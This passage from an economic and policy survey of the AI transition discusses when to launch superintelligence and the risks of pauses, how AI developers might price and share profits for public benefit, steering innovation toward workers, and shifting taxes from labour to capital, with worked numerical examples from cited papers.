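Häggström also objects that most people care about more than their own well-being. He expects that the average person would not accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Showing that people would benefit also does not establish that anyone may impose the risk on them. Häggström thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before launching superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent.

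In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he does not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete ethics. He studies it as one part of a more complex view, and thinks it matches government behaviour more closely than equal concern for all possible future people would. Critics in the discussion reply that governments plan many decades ahead in climate policy and nuclear waste rules, and that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

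One critic points out that the model gives the same score to a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97 percent of people. Almost everyone would call the second option monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom's reply appeals to two values that the model leaves out: deliberately killing people may be wrong for reasons other than its results, and choosing the victims by lottery would leave them and the survivors with very unequal lives.

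### Whether longer lives would follow

The 1,400-year figure is a simplification, and Bostrom says he chose it somewhat arbitrarily. The exact number matters little with a 3 percent discount rate, since even an endless life would be worth only 33 years today. Whether ordinary people would receive the treatments matters more. If only one person in a hundred lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise from 40 to about 54, and the 97 percent limit would fall to 25 percent. The other 99 would risk their lives without gaining any years. Some readers also fear outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using superintelligence to rule everyone else permanently.

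The model also assumes that death rates fall as soon as a launch succeeds. Bostrom acknowledges that medical advances from systems close to AGI would need long clinical trials and then time to spread worldwide. If treatments from superintelligence took ten years to arrive, many of the oldest and sickest would die before they could benefit, so as a group they would have much less reason to want an early launch.

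Medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. If death rates fell to 1/1,400 before deployment, the best pause in the scenario described above would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years for an initial risk of 50 percent. At a discount rate of 1.5 percent, it would be almost 15 years. People who confidently expected such a breakthrough would have reason to wait longer even before it came. Bostrom calculates these effects but does not estimate how likely a breakthrough is, so in his main results he in effect assumes that none is coming. If weaker AI made the world more dangerous and doubled the death rate, the best pause for an initial risk of 20 percent would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months.

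### When the gain is wealth

The economist Charles Jones (2024), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, studies a society in which AI makes consumption grow faster but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The society can stop using AI at any time and keep the consumption it has reached. In the simplest version, it should stop when

u(c) / (c·u′(c)) = g/δ

where g is the growth rate of consumption with AI and δ is the yearly risk. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people become richer, because they have more to lose and get less from each additional purchase.

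Suppose a year of life is now worth six years of consumption, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, and the risk is 1 percent a year. Under these assumptions, the society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, θ.

| Curvature θ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
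| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk were 2 percent, the society should not use AI at all, whatever the curvature. At θ = 2, even unlimited consumption would not justify a one-off risk above 14 percent.

Jones also finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces mortality. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, and AI would then lower some risks of death as well as adding a new one. Much of the gap between his cautious results and the high risks in Bostrom's tables therefore depends on whether AI would make lives much longer or only richer. The economic growth in Anthropic's scenarios would not by itself justify a large risk of extinction unless θ were close to 1.

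### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom does not recommend a particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could be worse than none. If a pause came too early and achieved nothing, people might refuse to support one later, when it would help more. Rules written in a hurry could burden useful products without reducing the main danger. If governments exempted national security work, research could move to the military, with more emphasis on weapons and less public oversight.

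A pause might also stop the training of new models while chips and algorithms kept improving. When it ended, developers could make a sudden leap in capabilities, and society would have had no time to adapt to intermediate systems. A temporary ban could become permanent. The people who decide when to end it are rarely very old or very sick, so each new group might prefer to wait a little longer.

Competition limits every kind of pause. A company that is ahead of its rivals can stop to make its system safer without a new regulator. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it ends automatically when a competitor catches up, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months. A lead that short might cover the first burst of safety research in his scenario, but not the full 1.3-year pause.

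A national moratorium can last longer, but other countries may continue development. An international ban would need strict verification, or development would shift to countries that refused to join or cheated. But if enforcement were very strict and the ban lasted too long, development could not restart anywhere. For a close race between the United States and China, Bostrom suggests a more limited agreement in which both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

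Some readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reply that many of these problems come from pauses that fail to stop development, and that military use and international rivalry are growing anyway. This is a good argument for better enforcement, but a government that can enforce a pause only at home would still face the problem. The same competition also threatens the strategy of developing AGI quickly and pausing afterwards, since a country that wins a close race may feel least able to stop at that point.

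### The 2026 pacing proposals

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but proposes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

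Between 10 and 15 million people die in 60 to 90 days. If the wait delayed superintelligence by that long, and superintelligence would have saved all of them, the wait would have to reduce extinction risk by up to 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive. How much it reduced the risk would depend on how much researchers learned from the stronger model. If safety progressed at a rate of 10 percent a year, the wait would be worthwhile only if the risk was above about 6 percent. At the 70 percent rate that Bostrom assumes just after AGI becomes available, it would be worthwhile at any risk above roughly half a percent.

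Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on 30 November that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. Companies could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, so the timing would depend on evidence, as in Bostrom's testing model. The proposal requires a reliable measure of ability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, but Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued in December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

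## An AI company that sets price and speed for public benefit

A developer controls the speed of the transition through its prices as well as its release dates. Lower prices lead other firms to adopt its AI faster and for more kinds of work, while higher prices slow adoption and give workers longer to move to other work. In *Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) calculate what a company should charge if it cares about more than profit. They conclude that it should usually charge less than an ordinary monopolist, even though this lowers the pay of the workers its AI replaces. The paper discloses that Restrepo sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council.

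### The monopoly price and the modified rule

To sell more, a monopolist has to lower its price on everything it sells. Its profit is highest when

(P − MC)/P = 1/ε

where P is the price, MC is the marginal cost of supplying one more unit, and ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. At an elasticity of 3, a third of the price is profit. For a company with social aims, Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 with a term M:

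(P − MC)/P = M/ε, with M = 1 − μ + μ·D + λ·S

The 1 represents the profit motive. The company values a dollar for the average household at μ dollars of profit, so a higher μ lowers the price. D is positive if the AI competes mainly with poor workers and negative if it competes mainly with rich ones. S reflects the percentage by which additional AI would cut exposed workers' pay, and λ is the weight the company puts on avoiding such cuts. D and S shrink as sales of AI grow relative to the work people still do.

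Suppose a job used to cost 100 in wages, AI can do it for 50, the elasticity is 3, and the workers have already moved to other jobs. The table shows profit and buyers' gains relative to an old wage bill of 100.

| M | Price | Work bought, relative to before AI | Profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 8.0 times | 0 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 4.6 times | 46 | 89 |
| 1 | 75 | 2.4 times | 59 | 39 |
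| 1.2 | 83 | 1.7 times | 58 | 22 |

Lowering M from 1 to 0.5 costs the company 13 and gives buyers 50, because the lower price nearly doubles how much work they buy. Raising M to 1.2 slows deployment, which would help maintain the wages of any workers still in the job.

### Results for 525 occupations

Lehr and Restrepo apply the rule to 525 American occupations. For each, they assume a single company develops AI that can do the work at half the cost. Workers leave the occupation at 4 percent a year, so half have left after about 17 years. A company that cares about welfare has μ = 0.5, and one that cares about stable pay has λ = 0.5. The table shows the markup as a percentage of cost.

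| Who sets the price | Markup at launch | Markup in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Profit-maximising company | 32% | 50% |
| Company that values profit and total welfare | 15% | 20% |
| The same, with extra weight on the poor | 15% for low-paid jobs, 14% for high-paid | 20% |
| Company that values profit and stable pay | Above 32%, most for low-paid jobs | 50% |
| Company with all these aims | 33% for low-paid jobs, 15% for high-paid | 20% |
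| Planner who values welfare and stable pay | 7% for low-paid jobs, under 1% for high-paid | 0% |

The profit-maximising markup rises over time because the remaining workers stop competing with the AI as they leave. The stability motive fades as they leave, and so does the case for an automation tax. The motive justifies a high price only in the early years, and mainly for AI that replaces low-paid workers, who lose a larger percentage of their pay.

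Even the cautious planner wants a much lower price than the profit-maximising company charges. The monopoly price already slows adoption too much, and a tax on automation would slow it further. Lehr and Restrepo's earlier case for such a tax assumed that the technology sold at cost.

Concern for the poor makes little difference to the best markup on AI because low-paid workers often live in households that are not poor. The average cashier's household is at the 42nd percentile of the income distribution, while the average economist's is at the 90th. Under the welfare weights implicit in the American tax system, an extra dollar for workers in the lowest-paid jobs is worth only about 1 cent more than a dollar for the average household, and an extra dollar for those in the best-paid jobs is worth 12 cents less. Making the weights ten times as strong raises the best markup on AI that replaces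 low-paid work by just one percentage point.

However, these weights depend on household income before AI arrives, and the model assumes that a dollar does not become more valuable to people as they get poorer. It therefore leaves out much of the reason for helping displaced workers. In the model, cutting the launch markup for a job with average pay from the profit-maximising level to the 15 percent level gives buyers 34 for every 100 of the old wage bill, while profits fall by 7 and workers still in the job lose 8. If those workers live on their wages alone and everyone else's consumption hardly changes, the price cut raises total utility when the curvature θ is below about 2.5 and lowers it when θ is higher. A utilitarian could therefore prefer the monopoly price for the first few years.

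Lehr and Restrepo also consider AI that does the work at a fifth of the old cost. Workers lose far more in this case, but the distributional and stability motives have less effect on the price, because pay can fall by at most 100 percent while the benefit of wider access keeps growing with the amount of AI in use. A high price is therefore a poor way to protect people from very capable AI, and they would need other help. If taxes and benefits already provide that help, the company has even less reason to restrict access. It also has little reason to restrict AI that creates new products, such as proteins for medical research, without replacing anyone.

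### Who should get the lowest prices

Korinek and Schnidman, in *Distributing the Windfall from Transformative Technologies*, also find that a developer does more good by lowering prices than by collecting large profits. They recommend charging lower prices to people in particular need, such as those in poor countries, and giving research and investment priority over consumption.

All households in the *Price of Intelligence* model buy the same amounts, so the model gives no reason to favour poor buyers. But *AI Benefits Post 1 Introducing AI Benefits* points out that, in practice, profit-maximising companies respond to what people are willing to pay, so they may neglect products that would do a lot for poor customers.

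The modified rule gives an estimate of how large the discounts could be. In the earlier example, a company with μ = 0.5 for American buyers charges them 60. With log utility, a dollar is worth twice as much to people who consume half as much as those buyers, so μ is 1 for them, M is 0, and they pay 50, which is the cost. For people who consume a quarter as much, M is −1 and the best price is 37.50, which is below cost. The company would have to stop customers in rich countries from buying at that price through accounts elsewhere.

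The argument for favouring research is that its benefits spread beyond the buyer and add to future output. Suppose a laboratory could use AI to make a discovery worth 200 to society but would earn only 55 from it. At a price of 60, the laboratory would not buy, while an advertising agency that expected to earn 65 would. A lower price for research corrects this. But when computing capacity is limited, every hour reserved for research is unavailable to poor users today. A planner with a high discount rate, or one who gives strong priority to people who are badly off now, would reserve less capacity for research.

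### Countries that import AI

A lower price matters more to countries that do not build AI, because the profits go abroad. In the model of a job with average pay, an importing country's buyers gain 66 at the profit-maximising launch price and its workers lose 34, leaving a net gain of 32. At the 15 percent markup, the net gain is 58. Most of the increase comes from wider use of AI, and the rest is money the foreign company no longer collects.

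*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) shows that a country that imports AI can end up worse off than it was without AI. Local firms adopt AI when it saves them money, ignoring the resulting fall in wages and the income the rest of the country loses when fees go overseas. The supplier can charge for each use, which raises local firms' costs, and for access, which reduces the number of firms that can enter the market. If a regulator caps one fee, the supplier raises the other, so a company's promise of low prices means little unless it covers both.

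Athey and Scott Morton also find that a high price does not always protect workers. When AI is moderately cheap, it replaces mainly unskilled workers, and a higher price helps them. When it is very cheap, it replaces skilled workers too, and the industry that uses it may again depend relatively heavily on unskilled labour. In that case, a higher price shrinks the industry and further lowers unskilled wages, which AI has already reduced. They call this "double harm".

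Coefficient Giving observes that the latest models already reach poor countries quickly, so price is not always the main obstacle. Weak telecommunications and a lack of local training data also limit what people can do with AI. Windfall Trust's *The case for a global push* adds that markets often fail to bring new technology to the poorest communities.

Discounts also cannot replace lost exports. The Philippines earns substantial income from call centres that serve foreign companies. A discount on AI for Filipino customers would not bring back an American client that had automated its calls, and giving the client the same discount would make it leave sooner. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) warn in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that labour-saving technology could in this way reverse the gains developing countries have made from world trade over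 the past half century.

### Whether a company can keep to the rule

A company can lower its price without its rivals' agreement, as long as it can still pay its bills. The formula covers the cost of supplying AI but not the cost of developing it. Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public. A company with such commitments has to earn well above marginal cost or find investors who will accept lower returns.

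A company would find it harder to slow deployment by itself. With five identical profit-maximising suppliers, Lehr and Restrepo's formula implies a launch markup of only about 6 percent, slightly below the planner's 7 percent for low-paid jobs. In that case competition has already made AI cheap, and the main remaining reason to depart from the market price is to protect workers by charging more. But if only one company raises its price, customers can switch to the others. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow development on its own and expects to lose to rivals unless its AI helps build better AI.

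The law does little to hold a company to this rule. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance shareholders' interests against its mission, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes that some investors may value the shares less for that reason. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this legal form does not make directors accountable to the public. The company set up the trust to fill that gap, but Mowshowitz finds that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether a company was following the rule, because they cannot see its marginal cost and a customer might be unable to tell a 15 percent markup from a 32 percent one.

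### Whether lower prices reach people who lose work

Korinek and Stiglitz distinguish two ways AI increases inequality: innovators collect a surplus, and wages fall for workers AI replaces. A lower price for AI reduces the innovators' surplus but makes those wages fall further.

Displaced workers also benefit from lower prices as consumers. If the workers AI replaces make up 1 percent of the population and buy 1 percent of what it produces, the price cut described above returns about 4 cents for each dollar it takes from their wages. If this happened in many jobs at once, displaced workers would break even on the price cut when they made up about 23 percent of buyers. Lower prices, like broad transfers, therefore compensate displaced workers better when displacement is widespread. These figures assume that firms pass on all their savings, but firms may keep some if access fees keep competitors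 out.

### Cheaper AI or donated profits

A company could instead charge the profit-maximising price and give money away. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donating a significant share of any extremely large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) finds that competing firms would benefit from making such a commitment under a wide range of conditions, and would rarely want to withdraw even after learning how capable their rivals were.

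In the first example, cutting the price from 75 to 60 costs shareholders 13 and gives buyers 50. If the company instead kept the high price and donated the 13, each donated dollar would have to do nearly four times as much good as a dollar gained by buyers to match the price cut. With log utility, this means recipients could consume at most about a quarter as much as buyers. Donations to people in extreme poverty easily meet this standard, but payments to most displaced office workers in rich countries would not. However, donations can be directed to specific people who have lost work, while a price cut cannot.

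Anthropic's pledges are the largest test of this approach so far. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) committed 5 percent of the company's shares to a fund that might give to charities or pay particular groups directly. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) valued the fund at about $74 billion on 23 November. The company also matches employees' donations of shares, and its seven founders have pledged 80 percent of their own. At the initial offer price, these pledges total about a sixth of the company's value. A sixth of the profit in the example is 10, not much less than the 13 that the price cut would cost.

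We do not yet know whether recipients would gain as much as buyers. Anthropic has not announced when the fund will pay out. Its filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided who will receive the money. *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that OpenAI is also exploring ways to share its profits. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) cites an estimate that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. That is about 0.1 percent of American GDP, compared with the 9 percent needed to hold cognitive workers' incomes steady in Anthropic's extreme scenario.

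Pledges of shares also give a company a reason to keep its prices high. The price cut in the example reduces profit by 22 percent. If the share price fell in proportion, Anthropic's fund would lose about $16 billion.

CIP's *Predistribution over Redistribution* argues for giving people wide opportunities to benefit from AI from the start, because sharing wealth afterwards may not be enough to include them economically or politically. Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* objects to both the Windfall Clause and later taxes and transfers on political grounds, because AI's owners may be able to avoid paying. A low price benefits the public immediately, but a company can raise it once customers have dismissed the staff who used to do the work. A long-term contract with a price ceiling would protect customers better than a mission statement.

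## Steering AI towards helping workers first, redistributing later

AI developers decide what their products do. Software that reads scans in place of a radiologist would affect pay very differently from software that helps the radiologist read them. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask when a government should push innovators towards technology that raises demand for workers. They find that such steering is most useful when taxes and transfers waste a lot of money and labour still has value. Once AI has made labour cheap enough, the government should rely more on redistribution.

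### What makes an innovation good for workers

The most obvious property is complementarity, meaning that the innovation raises the value of what workers do. Korinek and Stiglitz (2022) contrast Google Maps, which lets people who don't know a city earn a living as drivers there, with Waymo's driverless cars, which could put those drivers out of work.

However, technology that makes workers more productive can lower their pay. Suppose capital and labour each earn half of all income and firms cannot easily substitute one for the other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). Doubling what each worker can do then lowers wages by 11 percent, because labour becomes plentiful relative to capital. Doubling what each machine can do raises wages by 78 percent. In an earlier version of the paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) think something similar happened in ride-hailing. The apps cut the time drivers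 spent looking for passengers, which increased the supply of rides by more than the demand for drivers.

Labour's share of a product's cost also matters. If AI increases demand for home care, most of the extra spending goes to carers, whereas extra spending on data storage goes mainly to the owners of equipment. Workers also do better if customers buy a lot more when the price falls.

The last property is the income of the workers affected, since the same raise does more good for poorer people. Korinek and Stiglitz (2025) apply the same reasoning to prices, so an innovation is also more valuable if it lowers the prices of things poor people buy.

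### The planner's condition

Korinek and Stiglitz start with a government that cannot make transfers and can only influence technology, A. The best choice satisfies

Σ ω_i · u_i′(c_i) · (∂w/∂A) · ℓ_i = 0

where the sum runs over everyone in the economy. ω_i is the weight the government gives to person i, and u_i′(c_i) is that person's marginal utility. ℓ_i is the labour and capital they own, and ∂w/∂A is the effect of the technology on what labour and capital earn. The government should therefore push technology in a given direction until the gains and losses in people's earnings cancel out, counting each dollar by how much it matters to the person who gains or loses it. Without the weights and marginal utilities, the sum would equal the change in total output. Firms in a competitive market stop when that change reaches zero, which is the best point only if a dollar is worth the same to everyone.

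Real governments can make transfers, but they lose some of the money. In the 2025 version, the condition becomes

∂F/∂A = Σ φ_i′ · (∂w/∂A) · ℓ_i

where F is output and φ_i′ is the share of the last dollar of tax on person i that goes to waste. If nothing is wasted, the right side is zero and the government should simply choose the technology that produces the most. Otherwise, it should steer until moving another dollar to workers through technology wastes as much as moving it through taxes. Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, a lecture at the Bank of England, describes steering as a second-best policy for this reason.

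The government could steer AI by taxing or subsidising particular innovations, for example with a robot tax. It could also favour labour-using projects when it funds research, give works councils a say in what firms buy, or cut taxes on labour.

### How much to automate

One of the paper's applications divides production into many equally important tasks. Capital does a share A of them and workers do the rest. Output is

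F = (K/A)^A · (L/(1 − A))^(1−A)

where K is capital and L is labour. Capital owners receive a share A of output and workers receive 1 − A. If K is 0.4 and L is 0.6, output is highest when firms automate 40 percent of tasks, and they do so if nobody intervenes.

Now suppose that a tenth of the population owns all the capital, the rest live on wages, utility is logarithmic, and the government weights everyone equally. The table shows how much the government should automate, depending on how much of each dollar it loses when making transfers.

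| Loss per dollar transferred | Tasks automated | Output | Wages before transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 100 | 60 |
| 20% | 35% | 99.5 | 64.7 |
| 40% | 30% | 97.8 | 68.7 |
| 60% | 25% | 95.0 | 71.4 |
| Transfers impossible | 24% | 94.3 | 71.9 |

Cutting automation from 40 to 35 percent of tasks takes 5.2 from capital owners and gives workers 4.7, so only about a tenth of what capital owners lose is wasted. But once automation is down to 25 percent, a further cut wastes about 60 cents of every dollar they lose. A government with an efficient tax system should therefore steer only a little.

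Inventing new tasks for people could lower the automated share, A, without blocking machines, though Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that many new inventions would fit the model so neatly.

### Why the gain from steering rises and then falls

As AI lowers the value of labour, workers become poorer, so each extra dollar of pay helps them more. But steering AI towards raising wages also adds fewer dollars, since a 10 percent raise is worth little to someone whose wage has almost disappeared. Korinek and Stiglitz find that the first effect is larger initially, which favours steering. Past a critical threshold, the second effect becomes larger and the best policy shifts towards redistribution.

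For example, suppose a worker starts with a wage of 1 and receives another 0.4 from benefits and other sources, and that utility from consumption c is −1/c. The table compares steering that raises the wage by 10 percent with a transfer of 0.1.

| Wage | Utility gain from steering | Utility gain from the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.076 |
| 0.4 | 0.060 | 0.139 |
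| 0.2 | 0.054 | 0.238 |
| 0.1 | 0.039 | 0.333 |

The gain from steering peaks when the wage has fallen to about the level of the worker's other income. For a small raise and a curvature θ above 1, the peak comes when the wage equals other income divided by θ − 1. The peak therefore comes sooner in a country with generous benefits. With log utility, steering in this example loses value from the start, so whether it at first becomes more useful as wages fall depends on how quickly extra income becomes more valuable as people get poorer.

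After the threshold, technology can still improve people's lives in ways that don't raise their wages. Work provides meaning, status and company as well as income, and Korinek and Stiglitz show that firms in their model ignore these benefits because wages do not reflect them. The larger the cash payment everyone receives, the more weight the government should give to such non-monetary benefits. If wages eventually fell to zero, people who disliked their jobs would stop working, but those who enjoyed them might continue. Innovators could then concentrate on making that work more enjoyable and improving life outside it.

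In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek argues that governments should steer AI now and build the institutions for redistribution at the same time. Steering gives them more time to build those institutions. This is safer than waiting for the threshold, because governments might get as little warning as in Anthropic's extreme scenario.

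### When layoffs spread through local spending

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, give a reason for keeping people in work that does not depend on inequality. They model a region whose law practices, accounting offices and design studios already use generative AI. Each firm either keeps a full team that works with AI or replaces part of the team with AI it pays for by use. A full team earns the firm more per sale but must be paid even when business is slow. Employees spend much of their pay at other local firms, while AI fees go to a supplier elsewhere. No firm takes into account the sales its payroll creates for others.

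A firm gains from keeping its full team if

κ·M > d·K

where M is its sales, κ is the extra margin a team earns on each dollar of sales, K is the full team's payroll, and d is the share of the team that AI would replace. Suppose the payroll is 100 and AI could replace 90 percent of it. After paying for AI, a firm keeps 80 cents of each dollar of sales if it has a team and 30 cents if it has automated. Workers spend 60 percent of their pay on local services, and wages are fixed. Sales per firm are 190 if every firm keeps its team and 136 if every firm automates.

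| What other firms do | Profit with a full team | Profit after automating |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their teams | 52 | 47 |
| Automate | 8.8 | 30.8 |

Each firm does best by copying the others, so firms may all keep their teams or all dismiss staff, and either outcome can last. Every firm earns more if they all keep their teams, but once the teams are gone, no firm can restore those earnings by rebuilding alone. Development economists use the term "big push" for many factories opening together and becoming profitable because their workers buy each other's products. Here the process runs in reverse, as dismissed workers buy less from other firms. Firms reorganise at different times, so they may dismiss staff simply because they expect others to do so and sales to fall.

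### Rebuild, preserve or let go

Keeping all the teams is best for the region whenever both outcomes are possible, but once firms have dismissed people, restoring all the teams may not be worthwhile. Banerjee and Wang find that the best policy depends on how many teams are left. Above an upper threshold, firms should rebuild whenever they can, because each new team brings customers to the next. Below a lower threshold, too few teams remain to justify the cost of rebuilding, and automation should continue. Between the two thresholds, the region should keep the teams it has without adding more.

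The table applies their formulas to the example, with a discount rate of 10 percent, a chance to reorganise every four years on average, and a cost of 10 for a firm to automate. It measures the cost of rebuilding a team in years of the replaced workers' pay.

| Cost of rebuilding | Let teams go if fewer than | Preserve between | Rebuild if more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years' pay | 5% survive | No such range | 5% survive |
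| 3 years' pay | 15% survive | 15% and 33% | 33% survive |
| 4 years' pay | 15% survive | 15% and 61% | 61% survive |

Firms would not rebuild their teams on their own at any of these costs. Even if every other firm had a full team, a firm that rebuilt would gain only 5 a year, while its employees' spending would add about 43 a year to other firms' profits. Keeping a team costs much less than dismissing it and hiring again later, which is a good argument for acting before layoffs spread.

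Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms pay firms that keep their teams. If x is the share of firms with full teams and s is the benefit an additional team brings to other firms, each automated firm pays x·s and each firm with a team receives (1 − x)·s. Total payments always equal total receipts, so the scheme needs no public money. In the example, when 80 percent of firms have teams, each automated firm pays about 30 a year and each firm with a team receives about 7.6. Nobody pays once every firm has a team again.

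California and China already have similar schemes for cars, in which manufacturers that sell too few electric vehicles buy credits from those that sell more. Chinese carmakers spent 10.9 billion yuan on these credits in 2021. But a payment scheme may not be enough if firms still expect everyone else to automate, so the government may also have to convince them that others will rebuild.

The argument is strongest for a region that imports its AI, because Banerjee and Wang leave the AI supplier's profits out of their measure of welfare. The supplier's home country would want to count them. The effect also weakens if displaced workers quickly find other jobs and keep spending locally.

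It also depends on people still adding enough to what AI can do alone. If an automated firm in the example kept 33 cents of each dollar of sales instead of 30, no firm would keep its full team even if all the others did. Up to about 45 cents, the region would still be better off with the teams, but only a permanent policy could maintain them. Above that, the region would be better off with automation. As with steering, the case for protecting jobs eventually disappears as AI improves.

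### Telling helpful technology from replacement

Governments may not know in advance which technologies help workers. Noahpinion, in *Why trying to "shape" AI innovation to protect workers is a bad idea*, argues that no economist can predict this. AEI's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026) gives the example of cash machines, which people expected to eliminate bank tellers. The machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service.

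Even supporters of steering disagree about particular tools. Korinek and Stiglitz list headsets that guide less-skilled workers through complicated jobs as a technology that helps labour. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) imagine a very similar device that would let untrained people maintain aircraft, but they count it as harmful because it would make certified mechanics' skills less valuable. They distinguish five types of technology and consider only one, technology that creates new tasks for people, clearly good for workers.

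Gans objects in *WTF is pro-worker AI* that schools also make skills less scarce, yet nobody calls universal education bad for workers. The planner's condition handles this case better than the label "pro-worker" does. Suppose the device raised one person's pay from $40,000 to $50,000 and cut a mechanic's from $79,000 to $69,000. Total pay would not change, but with log utility, the first person's gain in utility would be about 1.6 times the mechanic's loss. A utilitarian would therefore approve of the device even though it lowered the value of expertise.

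Gans also thinks that economists should identify a market failure before they recommend steering. Korinek and Stiglitz's basic argument doesn't need one, because it rests on inequality and the cost of transfers. But they also find that firms may choose less efficient technology to weaken workers' bargaining power by making them easier to replace. The lost local spending in Banerjee and Wang's model is another market failure. A government can't work out from either failure which research projects to fund, so Gans's objection to picking technologies in advance is still strong.

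Korinek and Stiglitz reply that people often have a reasonable idea of who will gain and lose, and that innovators may know even when policymakers do not. A government could also commit to rewarding or taxing innovations once their effects are clear. This would avoid some bad guesses, but by then firms might have dismissed teams that are expensive to rebuild.

### Systems that can do both

General-purpose models are as hard to steer as they are to tax, because their effect on workers depends on how each firm uses them. Funding a particular kind of research has little effect on that choice, but policy can still influence how developers design products and how firms use them. A transfer like Banerjee and Wang's depends on whether a firm keeps its team, so officials would not have to classify the software, but they would have to decide what counts as a full team. Firms could keep idle staff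 to collect the payment, and it would be hard to decide whether a new company that had never employed a team should qualify.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that AI will usually work better as a collaborator than as a replacement. An assistant can be useful despite its mistakes because an expert checks its work, whereas a tool that works alone has to be right almost every time. But this advantage shrinks as AI becomes more reliable. Steering is therefore likely to work best early on and in jobs where people want a human to be involved, such as care and teaching. Elsewhere, a subsidy for AI that assists workers could fund the development of systems that later do the whole job.

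## Moving taxes and ownership from labour to capital before wages fall

Once AI has made labour so cheap that steering no longer helps workers much, governments have to rely on redistribution. Today they fund much of it by taxing wages, so a government that waits until AI has replaced most labour could need far more money just as its main source of revenue shrinks. On this pathway, governments introduce other taxes and give the public a share of productive capital while most people still live on their wages.

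### What happens to tax revenue

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages can raise. As a share of GDP, it is

s / (1 + ε·s)

where s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay. Americans currently pay about 25 percent of GDP in tax. To raise all of that from wages, the government would need a rate of 42 percent at a labour share of 60 percent, and 55 percent at the share in Anthropic's extreme scenario. If ε is 0.5, no wage tax could raise that much once the labour share fell below about 29 percent.

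Tax revenue can rise even as it shrinks as a share of GDP, if GDP grows fast enough. But Ieong, Saputra and colleagues warn governments in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* not to count on this, since most OECD countries tax labour much more heavily than capital. A government that takes 30 percent of labour income and 15 percent of capital income would collect 24 from a GDP of 100 without AI, and 28.8 from a GDP of 132 in the extreme scenario. The extra 4.8 would cover less than half of the roughly 12 needed to hold cognitive workers' incomes steady.

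### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood divide the transition into two stages. In the first, AI replaces labour but people still do most of the consuming. At this stage, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes, such as value-added tax. A 37.5 percent tax on everything people buy would raise as much as all American taxes do now. This tax would have the same effect as a 27 percent tax on wages plus a one-off 27 percent levy on existing wealth. Capital owners would therefore pay when they spent their money, even if they had never worked.

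A tax on investment income also reaches capital owners, but it discourages saving. At a return of 5 percent, a dollar saved today grows to 4.32 dollars in 30 years. If the government takes 30 percent of the return each year, it grows to only 2.81 dollars. A constant consumption tax applies the same rate to spending now and in 30 years, so nobody gains by spending sooner. Korinek and Lockwood prove that replacing the tax on ordinary investment returns with consumption and labour taxes can make everybody better off. But the proof assumes that people can borrow freely. Displaced workers who have no savings and cannot borrow would gain nothing from untaxed returns, so they would still need direct payments, as with Tabarrok's proposal.

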